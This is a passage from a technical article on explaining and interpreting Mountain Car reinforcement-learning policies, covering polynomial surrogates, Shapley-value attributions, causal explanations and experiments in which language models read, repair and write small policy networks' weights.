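The ratio of two policies' regrets is sensitive to errors in the estimate of the best possible return. If that return is −96 on the standard version, the velocity rule has a regret of 23.5 and Bishop and colleagues' rules have a regret of 0.17, which is 138 times smaller. If the true optimum were −95.8, the ratio would drop to 64. Huber and colleagues avoid this problem because they have an exact solution.

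The abstract on the conference website reports 268 times fewer parameters than neural networks, while the preprint's abstract reports 277 times fewer. Both report a 4.18-fold cut in regret. The difference in parameter savings hardly matters. A common network for this task, with two hidden layers of 64 units and one output, has 4,417 parameters, and dividing that by either figure gives 16 or 17, about as many as the polynomial above has with $n=3$.

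The saving depends on having few inputs. With $n=3$ and a full set of products, the number of coefficients is four to the power of the number of inputs. LunarLander has eight inputs, so it would need 65,536 coefficients, far more than the number of parameters in a typical network for that task. Huber and colleagues accordingly limit the method to low-dimensional control in their title.

### When a short formula explains something

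Huber and colleagues list explainability among the benefits of their policies, and a formula with 16 coefficients is certainly easier to print than a network. Printing it doesn't make it easy to read. Suppose a policy depends only on velocity, scaled to the range from −1 to 1, and equals $T_1(v)+0.5\,T_3(v)$. Both coefficients are positive, so it looks as if the car pushes in the direction of motion. Multiplying out gives

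$$v+0.5\,(4v^3-3v)=2v^3-0.5v,$$

which is negative for small positive $v$. At low speeds, the car pushes against its motion. The coefficients describe the policy exactly but would mislead anyone who read them one at a time. Bishop and colleagues' rules have a similar problem, since the braking appears only when one works out how the rules overlap.

Some people would still call such a formula an explanation, because anyone can use it to calculate what the agent will do in any state. Such calculations are useful, and Hein, Hentschel and colleagues used them to find a fault in a pole-balancing policy without interpreting its numbers physically. The policy had high average returns, but under its rules a cart near the right-hand end of the track would accelerate further right and leave it. The fault had not appeared in the test drives, which started nearer the middle.

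Calculating what a policy does is different from understanding why it works, and changing the task shows the difference. If the engine became 20% stronger, the velocity rule would still hold, because it comes from $dE/dt=0.001\,a\,v$ and only the constant would change. The threshold for a final push would change, but one could recalculate it by replacing 0.001 with 0.0012 in the energy equations. A fitted polynomial offers no way to tell which of its 16 coefficients should change or by how much, so it would need retraining.

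A formula that looks arbitrary can turn out to have a physical interpretation. In the expression $v-cx$, the term $cx$ is a switching velocity that varies along the track, because the car pushes right when $v>cx$. A positive $c$ makes the car brake before it turns on the left-hand slope. Such interpretations are easy to invent, so they need to be checked, for example by repeating the search. In pole-balancing, Hein and colleagues' ten genetic-programming runs produced equations with similar ratios between the variables, often differing only by an overall factor. Ratios that recur across independent runs probably reflect the task, whereas a term that appears in only one run may be an accident of the search.

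## Attributing actions and values to position and velocity

Rules, trees and formulas replace the agent's policy with a simpler one, while an attribution divides one of the agent's own outputs, such as the probability of pushing right, between position and velocity. The arithmetic is short with two inputs, but deciding what the agent would do given only one of them is hard.

### The Shapley value for two inputs

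The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so if the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always creates the majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders. All three therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3, despite their different sizes.

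For an agent, the players are the inputs. Let $f(C)$ be the agent's output when it knows only the inputs in the set $C$. With $F$ for the set of all inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\bigl[f(C\cup\{i\})-f(C)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $C$ come before $i$. Mountain Car has only two orders, position first or velocity first, so the sum reduces to

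$$\phi_v=\tfrac12\bigl[f(v)-f(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(x,v)-f(x)\bigr],$$

$$\phi_x=\tfrac12\bigl[f(x)-f(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(x,v)-f(v)\bigr].$$

These credits always add up to $f(x,v)-f(\varnothing)$, the difference between the output when both inputs are known and the output when neither is. Two inputs that make equal contributions in every order get equal credit, and an input that never changes the output gets none. If an agent follows one policy some of the time and another the rest, its credits are the average of the two policies' credits, weighted by how often it follows each. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing credit has all these properties.

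This proof, which people often cite as the reason to trust Shapley values, assumes that $f$ is already defined for every subset of the inputs. A trained network defines only $f(x,v)$, so whoever computes the attribution has to supply the other three values, for position alone, velocity alone and neither input.

### What the agent does when an input is hidden

Beechey and colleagues reject training a new agent that sees only position and using its actions for $f(x)$. The new agent solves a different problem, and its behaviour may have little to do with the original's, particularly if the original performed poorly. They also reject feeding the network a fixed placeholder, because the network was not trained to treat that value as "unknown". On Mountain Car, a velocity of 0 would be an especially bad placeholder because it describes a car at rest.

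Most work instead fills in the hidden input with values from visited states and averages the agent's outputs. There are two common ways to do this. When velocity is hidden, the *marginal* method draws it from all visited states, while the *conditional* method draws it only from those that share the car's current position.

The velocity rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the car is moving right, so the rule pushes right, and take the output to be the probability of that push. Assume that 60% of all visited states have positive velocity, and that 90% of those at the car's current position do. (These are invented figures, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

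| Known inputs | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Velocity only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position only | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Credit to velocity** | **0.40** | **0.25** |
| **Credit to position** | **0** | **0.15** |

The methods differ only in the row for position. Under the conditional method, velocity gets $\tfrac12(0.40+0.10)=0.25$ and position gets $\tfrac12(0.30+0)=0.15$, although the velocity rule does not use position.

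The 0.15 is correct for the conditional method, which credits position for the information it gives about the push. Someone who could see only the car's position would guess the push correctly 90% of the time, up from 60% without it. But the 0.15 is misleading as a description of how the policy works. An engineer might conclude that a faulty position sensor would affect the driving, when the car would drive exactly as before.

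Conditional credit also varies along the track for reasons unrelated to the policy. Close to the flag, the car is moving right in every visited state, so position and velocity get 0.20 each. Far up the left-hand slope, the car might pass each point about equally often in both directions, in which case position gets −0.05 and velocity 0.45. Starting the car elsewhere would change these numbers even if the policy stayed the same.

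The marginal method correctly gives position no credit here, but it can mislead when applied to a neural network. It combines positions and velocities that never occur together, such as a position just below the flag with a fast roll to the left. The velocity rule still gives a sensible answer for that state, but a neural network's output there is extrapolation, which the method includes in its average.

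Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method for this reason, and add that networks usually make some use of every input, so giving zero credit to an unused input rarely matters. That argument is weaker on Mountain Car, where a good policy can ignore position and a plot shows which combinations of position and velocity are impossible. The marginal method is better there for identifying which inputs a policy uses, provided that the impossible combinations don't dominate the average. Computing both takes almost no time, and a large gap between their results means that much of the credit comes from where the car tends to go.

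Another option is to account for which variables cause which, as *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2022) does for a robot arm. Mountain Car's simulator updates the velocity before the position. If we treat velocity as the cause of position for this reason, setting the position by hand gives no information about the velocity. For the velocity rule, velocity then again gets a credit of 0.40 and position gets 0. Over several steps, however, position also affects velocity through gravity, so the causal direction is a modelling choice.

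The signs of the credits need careful interpretation under any of these methods. When the car turns and starts rolling left, the probability of pushing right drops from 1 to 0 and velocity's marginal credit goes from 0.40 to −0.60, but velocity hasn't become more important. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) saw such jumps in a simulated swimming robot and, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against reading them as changes in importance. SHAP is a widely used software package for Shapley values, and its usual approximations are marginal.

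Averaging the credits over a whole drive doesn't help either, because Beechey and colleagues prove that conditional credits for an action's probability average to zero over the visited states, for every input and every policy. Summary charts therefore usually average the credits' absolute values, which hides whether an input made the action more or less likely.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

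So far the output has been an action. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour from its outcomes and from predictions of those outcomes. Each of the three has its own definition of $f$, and so its own Shapley values.

For *behaviour*, $f$ is the probability of an action $a$ in the current state $s$. If the agent knows only the inputs in $C$, this is the average probability over visited states $S$ that match $s$ on those inputs:

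$$f_{\text{beh}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr].$$

For *outcomes*, $f$ is the return the agent actually gets. The agent acts on partial knowledge whenever it is in state $s$, using the probabilities above, and follows its normal policy everywhere else.

For *predictions*, $f$ is somebody's estimate $\hat v$ of the return, averaged in the same way:

$$f_{\text{pred}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat v(S)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr].$$

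Hiding an input from the predictor doesn't change how the car drives.

On Mountain Car, outcome credits follow directly from behaviour credits. A car on its way to the flag practically never returns to exactly the same position and velocity, so partial knowledge affects a single push. The return is then the average of the Q-values, weighted by the probability of each action, and Shapley values of a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the Shapley values:

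$$\phi_i^{\text{out}}=\sum_a q^\pi(s,a)\,\phi_i^{\text{beh}}(a).$$

With two actions, a feature's credit for the outcome is its behaviour credit multiplied by the number of steps the wrong push would add. In the conditional example, if pushing left would add 2 steps, velocity's credit for the outcome is $2\times0.25=0.5$ steps and position's is $2\times0.15=0.3$ steps.

As an example of attributing a prediction, suppose the car has 20 steps to go and $\hat v$ is accurate. In drives of 120 steps, visited states have about 60 steps to go on average. Assume this average is 30 among visited states with the car's velocity and 24 among those with its position. Velocity then accounts for $\tfrac12(30+4)=17$ steps of the 40-step difference between the car's state and the overall average, and position accounts for $\tfrac12(36+10)=23$.

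| Target | Credit to velocity | Credit to position | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.25 | 0.15 | probability of pushing right |
| Outcome | 0.5 | 0.3 | steps saved |
| Prediction | 17 | 23 | steps |

Position gets the most credit for the value prediction, even though the velocity rule never uses position to choose an action. This is reasonable, since a car high on the right-hand slope is probably about to finish. But someone who sees a chart crediting position with 23 steps could easily conclude that the agent chooses its actions based on position.

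In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the prediction credits can instead all be zero. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and every state has a value of 0. In one position, the agent has to block the opponent's line or lose. All nine squares get zero credit for the prediction, because the predicted return is 0 whichever squares are hidden. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and would then lose.

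A feature can also receive credit for the predicted return but none for the outcome. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) describe a small grid on which moving north is always best. The Q-values for moving north are 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones, and the agent visits all four equally often. In a lower square, learning the vertical coordinate reduces the predicted return from 8.5 to 8, so that coordinate gets a credit of −0.5. Its credit for the outcome is 0, since the agent would go north without knowing it.

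A Mountain Car policy that always pushes right ignores position and velocity, so neither can get any credit for its behaviour or its outcome. If the car never reaches the flag, the policy's correct value function is flat, as long as the time limit counts as an interruption. Prediction credits should then also be zero, and any nonzero credit would indicate errors in the agent's value network.

By these definitions, the earlier papers that applied SHAP to value functions explained predictions. Prediction credits can still help explain actions when an agent can change its inputs one at a time. In a dice game that Beechey and colleagues analyse, a die gets negative credit exactly when the best policy rerolls it. In Mountain Car, the car can't swap its position for a better one while keeping its velocity, so the credits can't be read this way.

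Even specialists are prone to errors when interpreting these attributions. The same three researchers later reported that in the 2023 paper they had swapped the credits for a taxi's two coordinates and discussed only some of the terms in the Shapley sum.

### One hidden step or a whole drive

Outcome credits on Mountain Car are usually tiny, because an input is hidden in only one state and a single wrong push rarely adds more than a couple of steps. They are much larger near the cliff in the value function, where braking by mistake can add 39 steps or more. With the same assumed shares of visited states, velocity would get a credit of nearly 10 steps or more and position nearly 6. A map of outcome credits should therefore be faint almost everywhere, with a bright band along the cliff.

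Hiding velocity for a whole episode is far more damaging than one would expect from these numbers. Engelhardt and colleagues ran this kind of test on a simulated lunar lander and five simulated walking or swimming robots. They computed each input's average absolute SHAP value for behaviour, then replaced the input with the input's own average value for entire episodes and measured the return.

In most tasks, hiding the inputs with the largest SHAP values reduced the return most. The correlation between an input's SHAP value and the return after hiding it was −0.91 for the swimmer and −0.83 for the lander, but −0.04 for a one-legged hopping robot. Hiding almost any input made the hopper fall over, even inputs with little influence on its actions. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that SHAP is a poorer guide to performance in tasks where small errors lead to sudden failure.

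Mountain Car wasn't among their tasks, but we can work out the result for the velocity rule. The velocities over a drive add up to roughly the distance from start to flag, so the average velocity is positive, about 0.008 for a 120-step drive. With velocity fixed at that value, the rule always pushes right and never reaches the flag. Fixing position instead changes nothing. The marginal credits of 0.40 and 0 agree with this, but the conditional credits of 0.25 and 0.15 suggest that fixing position would do some harm.

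For an agent that brakes before turning, even the marginal credits could be a poor guide to performance. Kundu's fastest network departs from the velocity rule in only 5% of the states it visits. If position matters mainly in those states, position's average credit for behaviour will be small even though it accounts for much of the network's advantage. Correlating the inputs' credits for behaviour with their effects on performance can't test this on Mountain Car, because two inputs give only two points and a line can always be drawn through both.

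### Computing the credits on a grid

Beechey and colleagues extend their definitions to agents that choose a force from a continuous range, where $f$ is the expected force instead of a probability. They don't work through an example because it would require estimating how often the agent visits each part of a continuous state space, which they consider beyond the scope of their paper.

On Mountain Car, counting is enough. Only the starting position is random, so for a policy that fixes one action per state, evenly spaced starts cover everything that can happen:

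1. Run the policy from 1,000 starting positions between −0.6 and −0.4. At 120 steps per drive, this gives about 120,000 visited states.
2. Divide position and velocity into 100 bins each and sort the visited states into the resulting cells.
3. To hide velocity, average the agent's force over all visited states in the car's position bin. To hide position, average over its velocity bin. To hide both, average over all visited states.
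4. Put these averages into the two-input formulas.
5. Repeat for every visited cell and draw one map for each input.

The same counts work for the three-action version, with the probability of an action in place of the force. Explaining outcomes also requires running the simulator from each state with each possible push and counting the steps to the flag. None of this requires sampling or the fast approximations that Beechey and Şimşek developed for agents with many inputs.

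If the bins are so narrow that each contains one visited state, the position alone identifies the state and therefore the action. In the running example, $f(x)$ rises to 1 and both inputs get a credit of 0.20. The same would happen with any policy, so we can't learn anything about the agent from the equal split. Beechey and colleagues' road-sign example also gives equal credit to direction and distance, because the car visits only two states and either input is enough to tell them apart.

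Very wide bins, by contrast, make knowing the position seem less informative than it is, because they mix states in which the car behaves differently. A sensible check is to halve the bin width, use more starting positions and see whether the maps change.

### Building a policy from Shapley values

Credits for single states don't add up to a description of the whole policy. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, try to bridge this gap by turning Shapley values into a readable rule. They test the method on CartPole and on a two-action version of Mountain Car. Later papers call it SILVER, short for "Shapley value-based Interpretable Policy Via Explanation Regression". It works as follows:

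1. Run a trained agent and record the states it visits.
2. Compute the Shapley values of all inputs in each state, using the conditional method. On Mountain Car, each state then has a pair of credits, its *Shapley vector*.
3. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
4. Look for boundary points, which are equally far from the centres of two clusters.
5. Look up the states that these points came from and fit a straight line through them.
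6. Choose the action according to the side of the line the car is on.

Li and colleagues applied this to agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, another algorithm that learns both a policy and a value function. Over 10 episodes of CartPole, all three rules achieved the maximum score of 500. On Mountain Car, the rule from the DQN agent did slightly worse than the agent itself, while the rules from the PPO and A2C agents did better than those agents. Scores also varied less from episode to episode, with a 23% reduction in variance according to the project's web page, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values*.

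The printed Mountain Car rules are short enough to check by hand:

| Agent | Push left when | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | $v<0.013x+0.0033$ | close to the velocity rule |
| PPO | $v<0.35x-0.3$ | never |
| A2C | $v<0.003x-0.12$ | never |

The DQN rule is good. At position −0.92, it switches from pushing left to pushing right while the car is still rolling left at about 0.009, which is nearly where the fastest known drive starts to brake. It also handles zero velocity, pushing right from rest anywhere in the start region.

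The other two rules can't be the ones Li and colleagues tested. Even at the right-hand edge of the track, the PPO rule pushes left only if the velocity is below −0.09, and the simulator doesn't allow velocities below −0.07. The A2C rule's threshold there is about −0.12. Both rules therefore always push right, so the car never reaches the flag. A misprint or a rescaling of the inputs could explain the mismatch. The PPO rule is the project page's example of a policy that people can validate.

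Li and colleagues prove that Shapley vectors for different actions are always separated, but this follows from the requirement that the credits in each state sum to the action minus the average action. If left counts as −1 and right as +1, and the agent pushes right 60% of the time, the average action is 0.2, so the credits sum to 0.8 when it pushes right and −1.2 when it pushes left. The sum identifies the action, which is already observable, but doesn't show how close the state is to one where the agent would switch actions.

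The rest of the vector doesn't show this for the velocity rule either, because the credits depend on the car's position and direction but not its speed. A car rolling right at 0.001 has the same Shapley vector as one at the same position rolling right at 0.06, though only the slow car is about to switch. SILVER therefore cannot reliably find the boundary of the simplest good policy on this task. A trained agent that brakes will have somewhat different vectors at low speeds, which may be why the DQN rule came out well.

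Li and colleagues don't compare their rules with a line fitted directly to the agent's states and actions, which would be the natural baseline because it uses the same recordings without the Shapley values. They also report returns instead of fidelity, though a surrogate that outperforms its agent must act differently from it in some states. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extends the approach to Atari games. It drops the boundary points and fits its surrogates to all recorded states and actions, using the Shapley values only to comment on the result.

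### Causal explanations of actions

Shapley values measure how inputs relate to an output, but they don't explain an action's purpose, which is often what someone wants to know when they ask why the car is backing up. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) answers such questions with a graph of causes and effects. A person draws the arrows between variables and labels them with actions. During training, the program fits an equation to each arrow to predict how the action changes the variable.

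To answer "Why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports the variable the action affects directly and the ones just before the reward. To answer "Why not that action?", it works out what the alternative would need or lead to and reports the differences. The main example is the strategy game StarCraft II, where the explanation for not building barracks is that the agent needs more supply depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

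In a study with 120 people, those who saw such explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 at predicting the StarCraft agent's next moves, compared with 8.5 for those who saw none. Their trust in the agent didn't rise significantly.

On Mountain Car, Madumal and colleagues tested only whether the fitted equations could predict a DQN agent's next action. Linear equations were 69.7% accurate, small neural networks 69.6% and decision trees 57.8%, all modest results for a task with three actions.

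The prediction method may be part of the problem. It assumes the agent will take the action linked to the largest predicted change in a variable. With exact equations for velocity, that action is always a push downhill, where the engine and gravity work together, so the method would get every uphill push wrong. With exact equations for position, the action is a push in the direction the car is about to move, which is almost the velocity rule. The result therefore depends heavily on which variables the graph's designer includes.

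A natural graph of single-step effects in Mountain Car runs from the engine to velocity, from velocity to position, and from position to the reward. The resulting explanation for a push to the left would be that the car is changing its velocity to reach the flag's position, but the same explanation would fit a push to the right. The reason to push left rather than right is that backing up now gives the car enough energy to clear the hill about 80 steps later, and the graph has no arrow for that delayed effect.

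## Reading and repairing a policy from its weights

Surrogates and attributions both start from a network's outputs. The weights have played little part so far because most people can't make sense of a list of 4,547 numbers, even when the network has only two inputs. In November 2026, several groups tried giving such lists to large language models.

The idea comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post of 2 November by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They printed the weights of small networks as text and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what the networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new network should have. They use the term *weight-space programming* for having a general-purpose language model read or write weights from a description in ordinary language, without running a training algorithm. *Weight-space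 programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) has since applied it to steering a real tractor.

According to Kundu's summary of the post's results, Astra named the game that each of four policies played. It also repaired the policy of a simulated car that drove into a ramp and stalled. The repair changed 3.5% of the policy's 171,664 weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. On a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout, a network that Astra wrote from scratch scored 517, while one trained with PPO for 500 million steps scored 25.

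Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the Breakout test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They think the PPO baseline was weak because another group's tuned PPO reached 679 on this game, though the scoring may have differed.

Most of the original tests had one to four attempts and no controls. Kundu repeated them with Claude Opus 5.5, usually with three to five attempts per network and with grading rules written in advance. Mountain Car appears in three of that study's four parts: reading, repairing and writing. The fourth is about editing a language model.

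### Naming the task

A network with two inputs and three outputs would be recognizable as a Mountain Car policy from its shape. Kundu therefore trained policies for four tasks with the same larger number of inputs and actions, keeping the extra inputs at 0. The first design had 8 inputs and 4 actions, and the second had 10 inputs and 5 actions. The prompt didn't name any candidate tasks or mention the padding.

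| Network | Correct, 8 inputs and 4 actions | Correct, 10 inputs and 5 actions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Acrobot | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mountain Car | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| LunarLander | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Untrained | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Most of Claude's answers matched the network's shape. The first design happened to have the same interface as LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, counting eight on copies with reordered hidden units. Its perfect score on LunarLander is therefore not evidence that it read the policy from the weights. The second design happened to match a benchmark with several interacting agents, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts.

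Claude based both of its correct Mountain Car answers in the first design on one input, whose weights ran up to ±17 while no other input had a weight above 0.8. It inferred that this input must have a tiny range and identified it as the car's velocity, which stays within ±0.07. The inference is sound, but the cue depends on how Kundu prepared the network. Kundu rescaled the inputs during training, then folded the rescaling into the first layer before saving it. If the rescaling stretched velocity to ±1, folding it in multiplied the velocity weights by about 14, so a weight of 17 was only about 1.2 during training. If Kundu had left the rescaling outside the network, the cue would have largely disappeared.

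In the second design, all seven correct replies mentioned padding or unused inputs, and the 21 replies that didn't mention them were all wrong. Training never changes the weights of an input that is always 0, so those weights keep the exact geometric pattern that the training program gave them at the start. In one reply about Acrobot, Claude looked for rows of weights that still had this pattern, concluded that six inputs were in use, and named Acrobot. This is real information about the learned network, but it only shows which inputs had their weights changed by training, not what the network does with those inputs.

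Claude recognised all six untrained networks, which rules out the simplest failure, naming a task whatever numbers it receives. In the first design, it cited the range from which the software draws starting weights, ±0.18 for a layer with 32 inputs.

The reordered copies were a weaker control. Reordering hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, so a good reader should give the same answer. But it also keeps the same numbers in each input's row, and Claude reads row by row. Goworek and colleagues used a stricter control on the four game-playing networks from the MIT post, shuffling the weights within each matrix. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts with the original weights but did no better than chance with the shuffled ones, so they were using the arrangement of the weights.

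They may be using only a small part of it. On three new games that Goworek and colleagues designed and trained policies on, Astra recovered where objects appear on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does. The layout comes from the first layer, where a person can also see it in a simple heatmap.

Kundu's Atari policies, which take the console's 128 bytes of memory as input, show how much recall can contribute. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It correctly picked out the bytes with the largest weights, then matched them to published memory maps it remembered. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes but remembered no map that fitted them, and it was wrong every time. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly describes its tested model's reading of weights as "local arithmetic plus priors".

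### Repairing a policy that only pushes right

The repair test used the policy that always pushes right, which Kundu's short-sighted reward had produced. Claude received the policy's weights, the simulator's source code and one recorded episode. It had to return a diagnosis and a list of new weights in a single reply, without running anything. Kundu ran the same test on a LunarLander policy. That policy hovered until time ran out because its training reward didn't penalize hovering but penalized coming to rest as much as crashing.

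| | Mountain Car | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Success before the edit | 0% | 0% |
| Success after the best of five edits | 100% | 85.6% |
| Success after the median edit | 99.9% | 84.9% |
| Weights changed by the best edit | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Success of a hand-written controller | 100% | 80.3% |

Success means reaching the flag in Mountain Car and coming to rest between the two flags in LunarLander, over 1,024 episodes.

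All five Mountain Car edits install the same mechanism:

1. A unit in the first hidden layer computes $h=\tanh(1000\,v)$, where $v$ is the car's velocity. (One edit uses 10,000 instead of 1,000.)
2. A unit in the second layer computes $g=\tanh(10\,h)$.
3. The output layer gives pushing left a score of $-kg$, engine off 0 and pushing right $+kg$, for some large $k$. The network takes the action with the highest score.

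At a velocity of 0.001, the amount one push of the engine adds, $h$ is 0.76 and $g$ is almost 1, the upper limit of $\tanh$. At 0.0001, $g$ is still 0.76. So the two units act as a switch that detects the car's direction, and the network follows the velocity rule.

The best edit changed about 68 weights and left most of the trained network in place. It made $k$ so large that the new scores outweigh the old units by a margin of about 100. This was the only edit that pushed right from rest, probably because the new units output 0 at zero velocity, so the old network determines the action. The old network always pushes right, which is the fault Claude had to repair, but this seems to be a good first move.

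The other four edits disconnected the remaining 63 units in the second layer. Each unit has three output weights, so these disconnections account for 189 of the roughly 264 weights changed in the median edit. With those units disconnected, the three action scores tie when velocity is zero, and the simulator's interface breaks the tie by choosing the first action, left.

Starting left also caused the one failure in 1,024 episodes, but hitting the left wall doesn't by itself explain the timeout. Gravity at the wall is more than twice as strong as the engine, so it pulls the car away even if the network pushes left for a step. By the equations of motion, the car then needs only 39 steps in all to reach the flag, so it must have hit the wall after about step 160 to time out.

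A near miss would make the car that late. If it starts close to −0.49 and pushes left, it stops at about −0.85, the threshold for reaching the flag on the next swing. If it stops slightly short of the threshold, it climbs the right-hand hill almost to position 0.39, moving very slowly near the top, then rolls all the way back into the wall. By then too few steps remain. Only a very narrow band of starts leads to this, which fits a single failure in 1,024. Pushing right first avoids the problem, because the car then swings back left to about −1.0 or beyond from every start.

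### How much the diagnoses explained

Claude concluded that the output layer is "effectively rank-1 and biased", so pushing right always wins. *Rank-1* means that the three action scores rise and fall together in fixed proportions, as if the output layer received a single number from the 64 units. Claude also noted that the engine is weaker than gravity on the slope. Both points are correct, but only the remark about the output layer required the weights. The recorded episode already showed that all 200 actions were pushes to the right, and the source code gave the strengths of the engine and gravity.

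That remark is also incomplete. Claude cited a bias of 0.121 in favour of pushing right, but the policy's choices had an average entropy of 0.004, which means the score for pushing right typically exceeded the other two by around 8. Unless the other two biases were large and negative, most of this margin came from the hidden units. The short diagnosis doesn't explain how those units produce the margin from position and velocity.

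The LunarLander diagnosis was more informative about what the network had learned. According to all five replies, the policy keeps vertical speed at zero and hardly responds to height. Kundu checked this by measuring how the preference for firing the main engine changes with each input. It changed by −27.7 per unit of vertical speed and by −2.0 per unit of height. None of the replies identified the faulty training reward for either policy, but the prompts didn't contain enough information to work it out.

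The LunarLander edits made little use of this finding. All five replies disconnected the trained units and substituted a controller that comes with Gymnasium, recalled from memory, instead of making the obvious repair, which was to adjust the learned controller to respond more to height. The edited networks chose the same action as the Gymnasium controller in 86–90% of the states they visited. Three of the five landed between the flags more often than the original controller, apparently because small differences from it happened to help where the choice between actions was close.

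The edit in the MIT post preserved more of the original policy. It added a separate path through a few units in each layer that gets the car over the ramp and then switches off, so the trained network controls the car again. Kundu's best Mountain Car edit has a similar structure, but its path stays on whenever the car is moving, so the trained network hardly ever controls the car.

### Writing a policy from nothing

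In another experiment, Kundu gave Claude the source code and a network with every weight set to 0, and asked it for a complete policy. Claude again had one reply and no tools. The three Mountain Car networks all use the unit $\tanh(1000\,v)$, with different additions.

The first network's average return was −134.4, about 15 steps worse than the velocity rule's. Starting left probably accounts for most of the difference, since it added about 11 steps in the repair experiment.

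The second, with an average of −110.1, is the median network from the earlier comparison of scores. Claude derived the network's starting-position term by calculating the car's energy. The term probably chooses the first push, when velocity is 0 and the other unit is inactive. A car that starts to the right of about −0.49 can back up past −0.85 in one go and then drive straight to the flag, whereas a car that starts further left does better to push right first.

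The third is the best network from that comparison, at −103.7, and its addition is the braking band.

Kundu ran the same test on four other tasks, with final PPO agents for comparison.

| Task | What Claude wrote | Returns | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | velocity rule with additions | −134.4, −110.1, −103.7 | −200.0 |
| CartPole | one weighted sum of the four inputs | 500, 500, 500 | 500.0 |
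| Acrobot | simple swing-up rule | no answer, −283.5, −172.8 | −76.4 |
| LunarLander | Gymnasium's controller, from memory | 249.9 to 260.6 | 266.1 |
| Atari Breakout | paddle follows the ball | 24.5 to 51.2 | 27.5 |

The CartPole policy is the easiest to read. With $x$ for the cart's position, $\theta$ for the pole's angle and dots for their speeds, it computes

$$s=x+1.7\,\dot x+19\,\theta+3.5\,\dot\theta$$

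and uses the sign of $s$ to choose between left and right. Only six of the 4,610 weights are not 0. The Breakout networks again relied on remembered memory addresses.

PPO never reached the flag on Mountain Car's unmodified reward, so beating it there means little. With the safe form of reward shaping, based on the car's energy, PPO produced the policy used in the reading test. That policy averaged −116.5, and Claude's second and third networks also beat it.

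Claude did poorly on Acrobot at first because it had no good formula for a fast swing-up, but it improved when Kundu let it test its weights. Five batches of 32 practice episodes showed that its first network applied the torque in the wrong direction. Claude corrected this and reached a return of −84.8 with only four non-zero weights. On LunarLander, 25 batches raised the return to 277.4, above both PPO and Gymnasium's controller, and the network moved away from the remembered rules. Feedback therefore led Claude to new controllers, whereas the networks it wrote in one attempt had mostly reproduced known ones.

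### What would count as understanding the learned weights

In the writing experiment, Claude produced the same switch from $v$ whether it started from the failing policy or from a network of zeros, so it did not need the failing weights to find the solution. Those weights helped only with fitting the solution into the network, and they were even less necessary for the four edits that disconnected the old units.

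The repairs were still not trivial. Claude had to turn rules into weights without testing them, and in Kundu's results it did so correctly in every Mountain Car attempt. Goworek and colleagues call this compiling a program. They found that earlier models could write a good policy as Python code about a generation before they could write one as weights, and that the networks Astra wrote still scored only half to two-thirds as well as its programs. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests that such abilities probably emerged because Astra had trained on earlier experiments by people.

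A better test of understanding would require an answer that nobody can derive from the task alone. A model could receive the weights of the trained policy that averages −116.5 and predict where on the plot of position and velocity the policy switches from left to right. It could also predict what happens when someone removes a particular unit. Or a researcher could damage a good policy in one small region of the plot and ask the model to restore the original actions there without changing the actions elsewhere. Installing the velocity rule would fail this last test because it would change the policy's braking outside the damaged region.

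Goworek and colleagues ran a demanding version of the first test on a network that Astra had written for Breakout. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated its weights into Python. They could analyse the weights with code but couldn't run the network or the game. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models' translations of weaker written networks also reproduced those networks' faults, so the models weren't just writing programs that play sensibly.

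But a written network is far easier to translate than a trained one. The written Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Its weights are so large that the units in its second layer are always fully on or off. A network trained with PPO uses nearly all of its weights, which have a median size of 0.08, and spreads its computation across many units. A successful translation of a written network shows that a language model can recover a program from weights that already encode one, but nobody has shown that it can do so from the weights of a trained Mountain Car policy that drives well.

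### A benchmark for reading, fixing and writing

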